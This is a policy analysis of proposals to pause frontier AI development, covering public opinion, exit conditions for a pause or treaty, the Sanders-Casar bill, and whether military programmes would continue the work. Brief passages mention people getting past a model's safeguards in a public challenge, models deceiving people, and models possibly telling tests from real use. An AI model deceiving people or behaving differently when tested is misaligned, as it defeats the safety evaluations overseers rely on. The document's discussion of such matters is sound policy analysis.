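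Americans, by contrast, came to accept in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In a 1969 Harris poll, most thought it was against God's will. The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, and in a Gallup poll the following month 60 per cent of Americans approved of IVF and 28 per cent did not. By 2024, 82 per cent considered it morally acceptable. People had seen healthy children born through IVF, and many knew a couple who had used it.

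American policy on research funding lagged far behind public opinion. From 1975 federal rules required an ethics board to review any IVF study that wanted government money. The board judged such research acceptable in 1979, but the government let the board lapse the next year and appointed no replacement, so no study could be approved. Congress removed the requirement in 1993, 15 years after Gallup had found a majority in favour of IVF. It has since barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, renewing the ban each year. Private clinics could offer IVF throughout, so patients had less reason to fight over research money.

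People came to accept IVF as they got used to it, but familiarity has not reassured them about AI in the same way. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 48 per cent of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points from June. Over two years, the share who were extremely or very worried about it had risen by seven points, to 63 per cent. People can also like a product and distrust the industry. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. A pause would also prevent people from getting used to the more powerful models it prohibited.

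### Catastrophe, jobs or electricity

Voters' reasons for opposing AI matter because those who support a pause to protect jobs would still have reason to support it after safety improved. They might have even more reason, since a safe and more capable system could replace more workers.

In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and one-third saw a high risk of human extinction. The pollsters asked about each risk separately, so the answers do not show which one mattered most to people. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their single biggest concern, 24 per cent chose blackouts and 21 per cent chose job losses.

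People give other reasons again when they answer in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57 per cent rated the risks to society as high. Of those, 27 per cent mainly feared that AI would erode human skills and relationships, 18 per cent mentioned false information, and 17 per cent mentioned people's ability to control AI. The last group was not necessarily thinking of catastrophe, since one man in it complained that society regulates too slowly.

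That survey predates the incidents of summer 2026, which probably made loss of control a more common worry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but almost as many said the same about protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways, so the people worried about jobs and those worried about control overlap heavily.

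Suppose 60 of every 100 voters support a pause, 20 of them mainly because they fear catastrophe and 40 for other reasons. If researchers solved the safety problem and all 20 changed their minds, support would fall to 40. Supporters would no longer be a majority of voters, but a minority of about that size in the Senate can block repeal under its rules.

Some of the 20 might not believe the announcement. In the Fox News poll of January 2026, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it. Gallup found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems, while 48 per cent wanted the government to do it. An official who declared AI safe enough for development to resume might need the backing of independent experts.

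### What the midterms showed

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argued that voters had used the elections to ask for a pause on AI itself. David Krueger is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that warns about AI's dangers. He noted that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres had gone against the industry. In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott lost to a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres. In New Hampshire, Republican governor Kelly Ayotte also called for a moratorium and won. Krueger also cited polls in which most Americans wanted AI companies to pause, even if China did not.

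The Texas result is weak evidence, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and won every statewide office there. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted directly on data centres, although such votes tend to take place where opposition is already high. But a resident can vote against a data centre because of noise or her electricity bill and have no opinion about training runs.

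AIPI tested how much of that opposition was about AI in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Support for a ban on local data centres fell by about a third, from 57 to 38 per cent of voters, when they could choose AI standards instead. This supports Krueger's view that the anger was partly about AI itself, but it also suggests that many of the ban's supporters would settle for regulation.

The CBS News poll, of 2,051 adults in mid-September, contradicts him more directly. Most people wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted it stopped completely, because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. 80,000 Hours, which also favours slowing down, ranked AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans. The CBS result seems to conflict with polls in which about half of Americans choose a pause. Perhaps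 people think of a pause as temporary, in which case it would lose some support if it began to look permanent.

In the first week of December a new group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign to halt all frontier development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group is following the example of the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. About 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, and in 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected the idea and the United States continued to build new weapons.

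## Can a pause be written so that it ends at the right time?

Legislators can write the end of a pause into the law that starts it, so that lifting it depends less on what voters think years later. But the pause could still lapse while the danger remains or stay in force after the danger has gone, and a clause that guards against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely.

Finke examines this problem for a treaty in which China and the members of NATO cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would rise in steps as the signatories met agreed conditions, until it no longer restricted anyone. He assumes that no signatory can shut down another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

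### Four criteria and seven conditions

Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether it is met when the risks of advanced AI have been dealt with and not before, even if developers try to game it and opponents of AI try to block it;
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell that it has been met, from evidence that all the signatories trust;
- preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind about AI has a lawful way out, since without one it is more likely to cheat;
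- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In this ranking, he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect it to make them much richer. Governments that expect larger gains from AI lose more if restrictions outlast the danger.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
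|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body proposes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

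These grades are Finke's own judgements, and some are debatable. He rates an absence of incidents as highly verifiable, yet acknowledges it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. A few years without incidents under a cap would also provide little evidence about models above it. Anyone who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an incident.

A treaty with no exit condition can still end. Under international treaty law, the parties can end it by unanimous consent, and a state can sometimes leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks it might count as such a change if a country outside the treaty came close to overtaking its members.

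Negotiators would have little to copy, since none of the treaties Finke surveyed has criteria for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mainly contain time limits and rules for states that want to leave early.

### A fixed date, or a vote to renew

A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the safety work is finished. It also encourages developers to prepare for the day the pause ends. Naval treaties barred Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, and Japan was already designing the largest battleships ever built.

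An AI developer could do much the same. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for the largest type of data centre is 12 months. A company that expected a cap to expire in January 2031 could start building in January 2030 and begin a very large training run as soon as the cap ended. The treaty might then have to restrict preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Developers would spend less on preparing if they expected governments to extend the cap, but then the expiry date would do little to reassure people who feared a permanent pause.

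A vote to renew lets governments consider new evidence, but renewal can become routine, as it did with the American moratorium on internet taxes. In a treaty, the outcome depends largely on what extensions the terms allow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, and when that ended in 1995 its members made the treaty permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed an extension of no more than five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in 2026. A cap on extensions can therefore prevent a treaty from becoming permanent, but it also ends the restrictions even if the risk has not fallen.

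### An expert finding

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, quoted in *AI Data Center Moratorium* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, would ban the development of superintelligence until two conditions were met. Scientists would have to reach a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to support the work strongly. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

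A legislature that adopted this wording would have to choose the scientists and decide how many dissenters to allow. If it required 90 per cent agreement on a panel of 20, three holdouts could keep the ban in force. It would also have to measure public support, which fears about jobs could keep low whatever the scientists found.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty for a longer pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last "until proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented", which they say could take decades. A halt that long would probably be permanent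 by Matthew Barnett's definition, and they would regard that as acceptable.

Finke quotes three conditions that the MIRI authors propose for lifting the restrictions: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Requiring all three would make the halt much longer. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of all three being met in that time would be 12.5 per cent. The real chance would probably be higher, because a government willing to join a global project would also be likely to support strong controls.

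Scher and colleagues would let the signatories adjust the compute limits while the treaty was in force. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Few governments would need to agree to a change, but if both had to consent, either could keep the limits in place.

A treaty could instead appoint a council of experts and ask it a precise question. Finke considers asking whether unrestricted development would substantially raise the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. Governments might reject the answer because they cared more about unemployment than the council did, or because they were willing to accept more or less risk. A narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a list of agreed technical problems, would be easier to answer but might leave out the danger that mattered.

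It also matters whether the experts' finding has legal effect. The whaling commission's scientists produced a formula for safe catches, and Swiss researchers found no harm from genetically modified crops, but neither ended a moratorium. If a council's finding ended a pause automatically, governments and companies would fight over who its members were. Finke also expects some states to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

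### A measured safety result

A test that a model either passes or fails would avoid some of these arguments. Suppose a law required developers to show that a model behaved dangerously in fewer than one task in a million. A developer that runs n independent trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about three million trials. That might be feasible where a computer can grade the results. But the calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model cannot distinguish them from it.

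One of Finke's examples shows that a limited test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developer, Anthropic, opened a challenge to the public, several people got past the safeguards on every question within five days. A government that had ended a pause after the first test would have ended it too early.

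Developers could also keep retesting until a model passed. If an unsafe model had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and companies made 20 independent attempts with unsafe models, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A law could limit the number of attempts, but a limit might also block a safe model that had failed by chance.

Stricter tests carry the opposite risk, because a law requiring a test that nobody could pass would make the pause permanent, even if every legislator who voted for the law had wanted a short pause. Finke describes a proposal to extract the algorithms inside a neural network and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements, which many developers treat as intractable. Another proposal would require a complete, intelligible account of the concepts a network uses to produce its outputs, but researchers have not agreed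 on a precise version of this test. Finke does not recommend any of these tests as sufficient on its own.

### Withdrawal on notice

Withdrawal clauses let governments leave a treaty when the other conditions fail. Several of the treaties in Finke's survey let a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and in practice the state judges for itself whether this has happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty restricted, and it did not have to show that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

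This risks a sudden collapse. China would have little reason to keep its own cap if the United States left, so one government's decision could end the pause for all the signatories.

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months. If a signatory gave notice when construction began, its obligations would end at about the time the outsider was ready to train. But if intelligence agencies took two months to find the site, the signatory would still be bound for two months after the outsider was ready. A shorter notice period would reduce that risk but give other governments less time to persuade a signatory to stay.

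### Five years to decide how it ends

Finke recommends restricting training first and settling the exit conditions later. The signatories would create an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption to society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice.

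Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research on the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits on ozone-damaging chemicals two years later. Finke would instead impose the restrictions at once and set the exit conditions later. Researchers would then have five years to learn which safety methods worked and how the cap affected their own research.

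In his table, Finke cannot grade the plan on accuracy, the criterion he considers most important, because that depends on what the new organisation proposes. A government that wants to resume development could also simply reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that agreement among only some of the signatories could be enough, although the others might then withdraw.

If the signatories did accept conditions, the agreement would move to a phase for which Finke gives no time limit. Conditions that looked reasonable in the fifth year might turn out to be impossible to meet. His time limit therefore guards against a permanent pause only until the signatories agree on conditions. A second time limit would extend that protection but could end the restrictions before they had served their purpose.

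### A pause until a department is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

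The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, words the condition for ending the pause slightly differently, saying it would last until the regulator "is up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes". The difference could matter because large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so a strict reading of "fully staffed" might keep the pause in force for years.

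Either version depends on the state of a government department, not on whether advanced AI is safe. By Finke's criteria, it would be fairly easy to verify but not very accurate. A president who wanted development to resume could appoint a sympathetic secretary and have the department issue weak rules within months. Opponents of AI in the Senate could refuse to confirm a secretary, or Congress could withhold the money to hire staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. American research on test-tube babies could not get federal funding for more than a decade because the government let a required ethics board lapse.

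Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Creating the department and writing its first rules could easily take longer.

The permanent ban might delay advanced AI for much longer than the pause. It covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains and systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. Barnett used "advanced AI" to mean a system that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, and such a system would probably exceed people in most domains. The bill could therefore impose a permanent pause by his definition even if the temporary one ended on schedule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, had an even broader definition that included systems that only matched human performance across "a broad range" of domains.

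Some less capable systems might stay illegal too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people in some circumstances. If the department read the ban strictly, few frontier developers could resume work when the pause ended.

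The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced it. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reported that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. President Trump, who opposes such restrictions, could veto the bill.

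Sanders had already proposed a moratorium with a worse exit clause. His bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, introduced on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026), would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed another law and "such legislation expressly terminates the moratorium" (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). Congress can repeal any law by passing another, so the clause gives developers no additional way out. A later Congress could also regulate AI thoroughly and still leave the moratorium in place because the new law did not mention it.

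### A wait that ends unless an agency acts

Amodei's proposal would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for capability research. An agency could extend the wait, but it would end if the agency did nothing. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would continue if the department did nothing.

The default matters because officials risk more blame for permitting a disaster than for delaying something useful. Under Amodei's rule, a cautious official would have to order an extension and defend it. But the rule might end the wait too early, since an agency with too few experts could let it run out before anyone had examined the model properly.

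American merger law shows how such a wait can grow. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. The government can extend the wait by asking for more documents, and reviews extended this way often take many months. Three extensions of 90 days would lengthen Amodei's longest wait to almost a year. A law could prevent that by limiting the number of extensions and letting developers challenge them in court.

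### Can today's legislators bind tomorrow's?

No exit clause can stop a later legislature from changing it. The Swiss parliament extended a moratorium whose time limit was in the constitution, and Illinois lifted one before the condition for ending it was met. Calling a ban on superintelligence permanent would not make it more binding than a temporary one, because a later Congress could repeal it like any other law.

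Rules that make extension harder can also be changed. A legislature might promise to vote on each extension separately from any spending bill, but the next legislature could drop the promise. For example, a 2010 US law requires automatic spending cuts when new legislation adds to the deficit, but Congress has repeatedly voted to prevent those cuts.

A treaty binds governments more tightly, because no government can extend it or rewrite its conditions alone. But a government can usually withdraw, and its legislature may have little say. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress.

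An exit clause still decides what happens when politicians cannot agree, because the US Senate's voting rules favour whichever outcome needs no new law.

A legislature could use that advantage without relying on a single date. Suppose the law set a cap of 10^25 FLOP and doubled it every year unless Congress voted to freeze it. After five years the cap would be 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers would gain less by stockpiling chips, and supporters of the pause would need a new majority each time they wanted to freeze the cap. However, the schedule would be no more accurate than a fixed date. If safety research fell behind, the cap would keep rising until Congress acted.

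## Would a civilian pause bind the military, and could the military take over the work?

A pause restrains only the developers it covers. Europe's existing AI law and AI treaty exempt the armed forces, and the main American bill for a pause may not bind federal agencies. But the US military gets its frontier AI from companies, so a pause that stopped those companies would also keep the military from getting better models, unless the government built its own or paid the companies to continue.

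### What European law leaves out

Legislators drafting a European pause would probably start from the national security exemption in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that their makers or users intend "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever does the work. A private company that builds a system solely for the French army is therefore as exempt as the army itself. The EU's treaties also leave national security to each member state, so the EU probably could not impose a pause on its members' armed forces even if most governments wanted one.

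Because of the word "exclusively", the Act covers any model that a company sells to both an army and businesses, which includes most frontier models. A pause with the same wording would let a company keep training a model that only a defence ministry would use, but not a general model that the ministry had also ordered. The exemption would therefore encourage companies to build separate military models, which few outsiders could examine.

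The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments also exclude activities that protect national security, provided these comply with international law, including human rights law. Governments chose these exemptions when writing general rules for AI. A treaty to pause AI need not copy them, since arms-control treaties exist to bind armed forces.

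### Would the Sanders and Casar bill bind the Pentagon?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar apply the ban on superintelligence to any "person or entity", but they don't say whether that includes the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

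American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 2019 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to hold that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could challenge a patent under a 2011 law. Unless the bill's definitions clearly include federal agencies, the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to it. Congress has included them before, in the Atomic Energy Act, which counts government agencies among the "persons" it restricts, except for the agency that ran the nuclear programme.

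The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties keep private citizens from making bombs, while the government makes them legally. A similar ban on superintelligence would stop companies from building it but still allow the government to try.

Contractors are in a different position because the law treats a company as a person. A firm that trained a prohibited model for the Pentagon would risk losing its licence to operate, and its executives could go to prison. The Pentagon could avoid this by hiring the researchers and training the model itself, or it could ask Congress for an exemption. Congress could add the exemption to the defence authorisation bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades.

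Even a law that clearly bound federal agencies would be hard to enforce against them. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. But that department and the Pentagon would both answer to the president, who could settle any dispute over such an order in private.

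The bill might also give the government prohibited models. Companies that broke the law could have to surrender their technology to the federal government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Until officials destroyed it, the government would hold a working copy of a model that nobody else could legally possess. A legislature worried about the work moving to the military could forbid other agencies to copy or use the model.

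The direct limits on military AI that Congress has considered concern how the armed forces use it. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises a Senate bill that would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track people in the United States without a specific legal basis. The bill also urges the department to adopt AI "aggressively".

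### What defence officials say about a pause

In May 2023, two months after the open letter, Pentagon chief information officer John Sherman rejected a six-month pause on behalf of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, because he thought that stopping would risk giving China or Russia the lead. Demarest (2023) also reports in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* that the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects under way in early 2021, including navigation and targeting for a new army vehicle.

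The open letter would have affected few, if any, of those Pentagon projects. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and GPT-4 appeared two years after that count. Sherman's answer shows that defence officials disliked the idea of a pause, but it is poor evidence that they would have trained the prohibited systems themselves.

By September 2026 the department depended much more on frontier models. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to such models. Before its launch, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used any AI. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", as MeriTalk reported. He also said that American companies were ahead and that the department wanted to use their commercial dominance. The department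 would lose that advantage if a pause stopped those companies.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 relies on the same companies. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make the latest models available to its staff within 30 days of their public release. He also judged that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. During a pause, the department would have no new models to adopt under the 30-day rule. An official who shared Hegseth's view of the risks would then have a strong reason to look for models elsewhere, and would probably accept weaker safeguards than the companies had used.

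President Trump signed two further directives in early June. A national security memorandum ranks AI among the "most transformative technologies" for national security in American history. An executive order invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Companies still train the models, but according to R&D World (2026), the test that decides which ones qualify is already classified.

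Some officials and legislators are also considering more advanced AI. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, though preparing for such a system is a much smaller task than building one.

Trump announced in September that he would form an "AI Force" and appoint someone to lead federal AI policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head what is now the Super Intelligence Force. The name is not evidence of a plan to build superintelligence. Trump had told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*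 noted that he wanted official documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and seemed unaware of the term's technical meaning.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was over how it could use the company's models. Amodei told Hegseth that Anthropic would not supply the military without assurances that it would not use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These two conditions remained from 25 pages of restrictions, according to Hindustan Times, which summarised reporting by the *New York Times*. Hegseth considered both unacceptable.

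In February 2026 Amodei said publicly that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated its model as essential.

The department's later conduct was also inconsistent. In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic products from the software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it said they did not have to do so immediately, though a court ruling could change that. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The agency was looking for flaws in American military networks and in those of China,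 Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former official said that giving up Mythos entirely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

The NSA kept testing Mythos while the rest of the department was under orders to avoid it, which suggests that the agency had no equally good model of its own. The episode also suggests that agencies would seek exceptions to a pause, and often get them, whenever they thought a model was valuable enough. But testing Mythos would not have broken a pause on training, because its makers had already trained it and most proposed pauses would let everyone keep using existing models.

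Anthropic could insist on conditions because it owned the model and could refuse to sell. Researchers in a government laboratory could object or resign, but they could not withhold the model from the state.

### What the evidence from China can support

China's national policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, and its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company would therefore find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military. Neither the policy nor the law shows how often the state makes such demands or what it receives.

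Procurement records are the best public evidence of military spending on AI, but they are patchy. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, used 343 equipment contracts from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The records leave out secret purchases, and the estimate predates modern chatbots.

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the AI company DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers, a figure Reuters could not verify. Even if the figure is right, military units could be using DeepSeek's published models without the company's help, because anyone may download them.

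Chinese officials and experts have said little publicly about what a pause would mean for the armed forces. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts in the state-run *Global Times* who considered American talk of a slowdown an attempt to hold China back. One expected no company to really slow down. A Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "vicious competition". None of them discussed what the military would do if civilian laboratories stopped.

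A Chinese military project would face the same chip shortage as Chinese companies, although the military might get first claim on existing chips. American experts put China about six months behind in models but several years behind in making advanced chips.

### How the work could move

If the law allowed it, the military could most easily take over the work by contracting with the companies already doing it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a pause exempted military work, the Pentagon could extend such agreements to cover training. The companies would do this work for the military with the same staff, chips and buildings. This could happen within weeks, much faster than building a government laboratory.

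If the law bound contractors, the government would have to employ researchers directly. The US Army gave four technology executives part-time commissions in June 2025, including people from Meta and OpenAI, so it can bring in a few advisers quickly. Recruiting hundreds of researchers would be harder. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, far less than frontier laboratories offer. Security clearances also normally require American citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Some have since become citizens, but many could not work on a classified project without a change in the rules.

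Other researchers would refuse to work for the military. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google did not renew its contract. A pause might change some minds, since a researcher who could no longer do frontier work at a company might prefer military work to none. Military work would probably appeal most to people who cared about the research and had few worries about its risks.

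Chips are easier to move than people, but the government has no simple power to seize them. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must renew periodically, lets a president require companies to put government orders first. It originally also allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president could more easily direct new chips to a military project or rent existing ones.

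A pause might not leave many chips idle. Companies use chips to run existing models for customers as well as to train new ones, and customer demand would continue. A data centre owner who lost a training contract might rent the chips to businesses rather than to the Pentagon.

Classification usually comes after one of these steps. American officials can generally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, so they could not declare a company's research secret just because it had become dangerous. Once the company was working under a government contract, they could classify the results and require everyone involved to hold a clearance. That secrecy would make it harder for excluded researchers, journalists and most members of Congress to learn whether the work had continued.

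### Proposals for a state-led project

Some people want the government to lead frontier development without a pause. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before China did. Congress would give the government broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the materials needed the highest priority rating, so that suppliers filled those orders first.

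Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a similar project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood how much military power superintelligence could bring. The companies might keep their names and shareholders and work with the state much as aircraft manufacturers do, while the core researchers would move to a secure site. He also thought such a project was necessary, because he did not trust a start-up to control superintelligence or keep it safe from spies.

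Both plans would speed up development, and neither was a response to a pause. Both relied on private companies for most of the work. If a country adopted one alongside a civilian pause, development would move fully into a military programme, with the companies' staff and chips continuing under military direction.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected China to respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, possibly by sabotaging the project or attacking its data centres. If they are right, a state-led project during a pause would be more dangerous than the commercial race it replaced. Aschenbrenner would answer that the race was coming anyway, and that a government could at least guard its secrets. Their disagreement depends on whether a rival would believe the project threatened its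 survival, which nobody can test in advance.

The closest existing programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump began in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It uses the Department of Energy's national laboratories and supercomputers to apply AI to science. The department also oversees nuclear weapons, so it already has secure sites and staff with security clearances. But the Genesis Mission works with commercial AI companies, and its stated purpose is scientific discovery, not building a general model more capable than theirs.

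### Who has the money, the chips and the researchers?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter results. The table compares this with several sums of American public money and the rough cost of one very large data centre.

| Item | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
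| Capital spending planned by the four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 100% |
| US national and military intelligence budgets, all purposes, 2024 | $106 billion | 15% |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre, rough industry estimate | $50 billion | 7% |
| Pentagon request for autonomy and AI, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1.8% |
| Maximum value of the Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |

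The companies' total includes some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion was for drones and other autonomous vehicles, and only about $200 million was specifically for AI and automation. The administration asked for much more for autonomous weapons in 2027. Even if the $13.4 billion quadrupled and all of it went on frontier AI, it would be about 7 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend.

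The Pentagon would not need to match the companies' total spending to train one frontier model, however. A $50 billion data centre would cost about 5 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, or the price of four aircraft carriers. Congress could fund that if it thought national security required it. Time would then be a bigger obstacle than money, because even the fastest construction planned for the largest type of data centre would take about a year.

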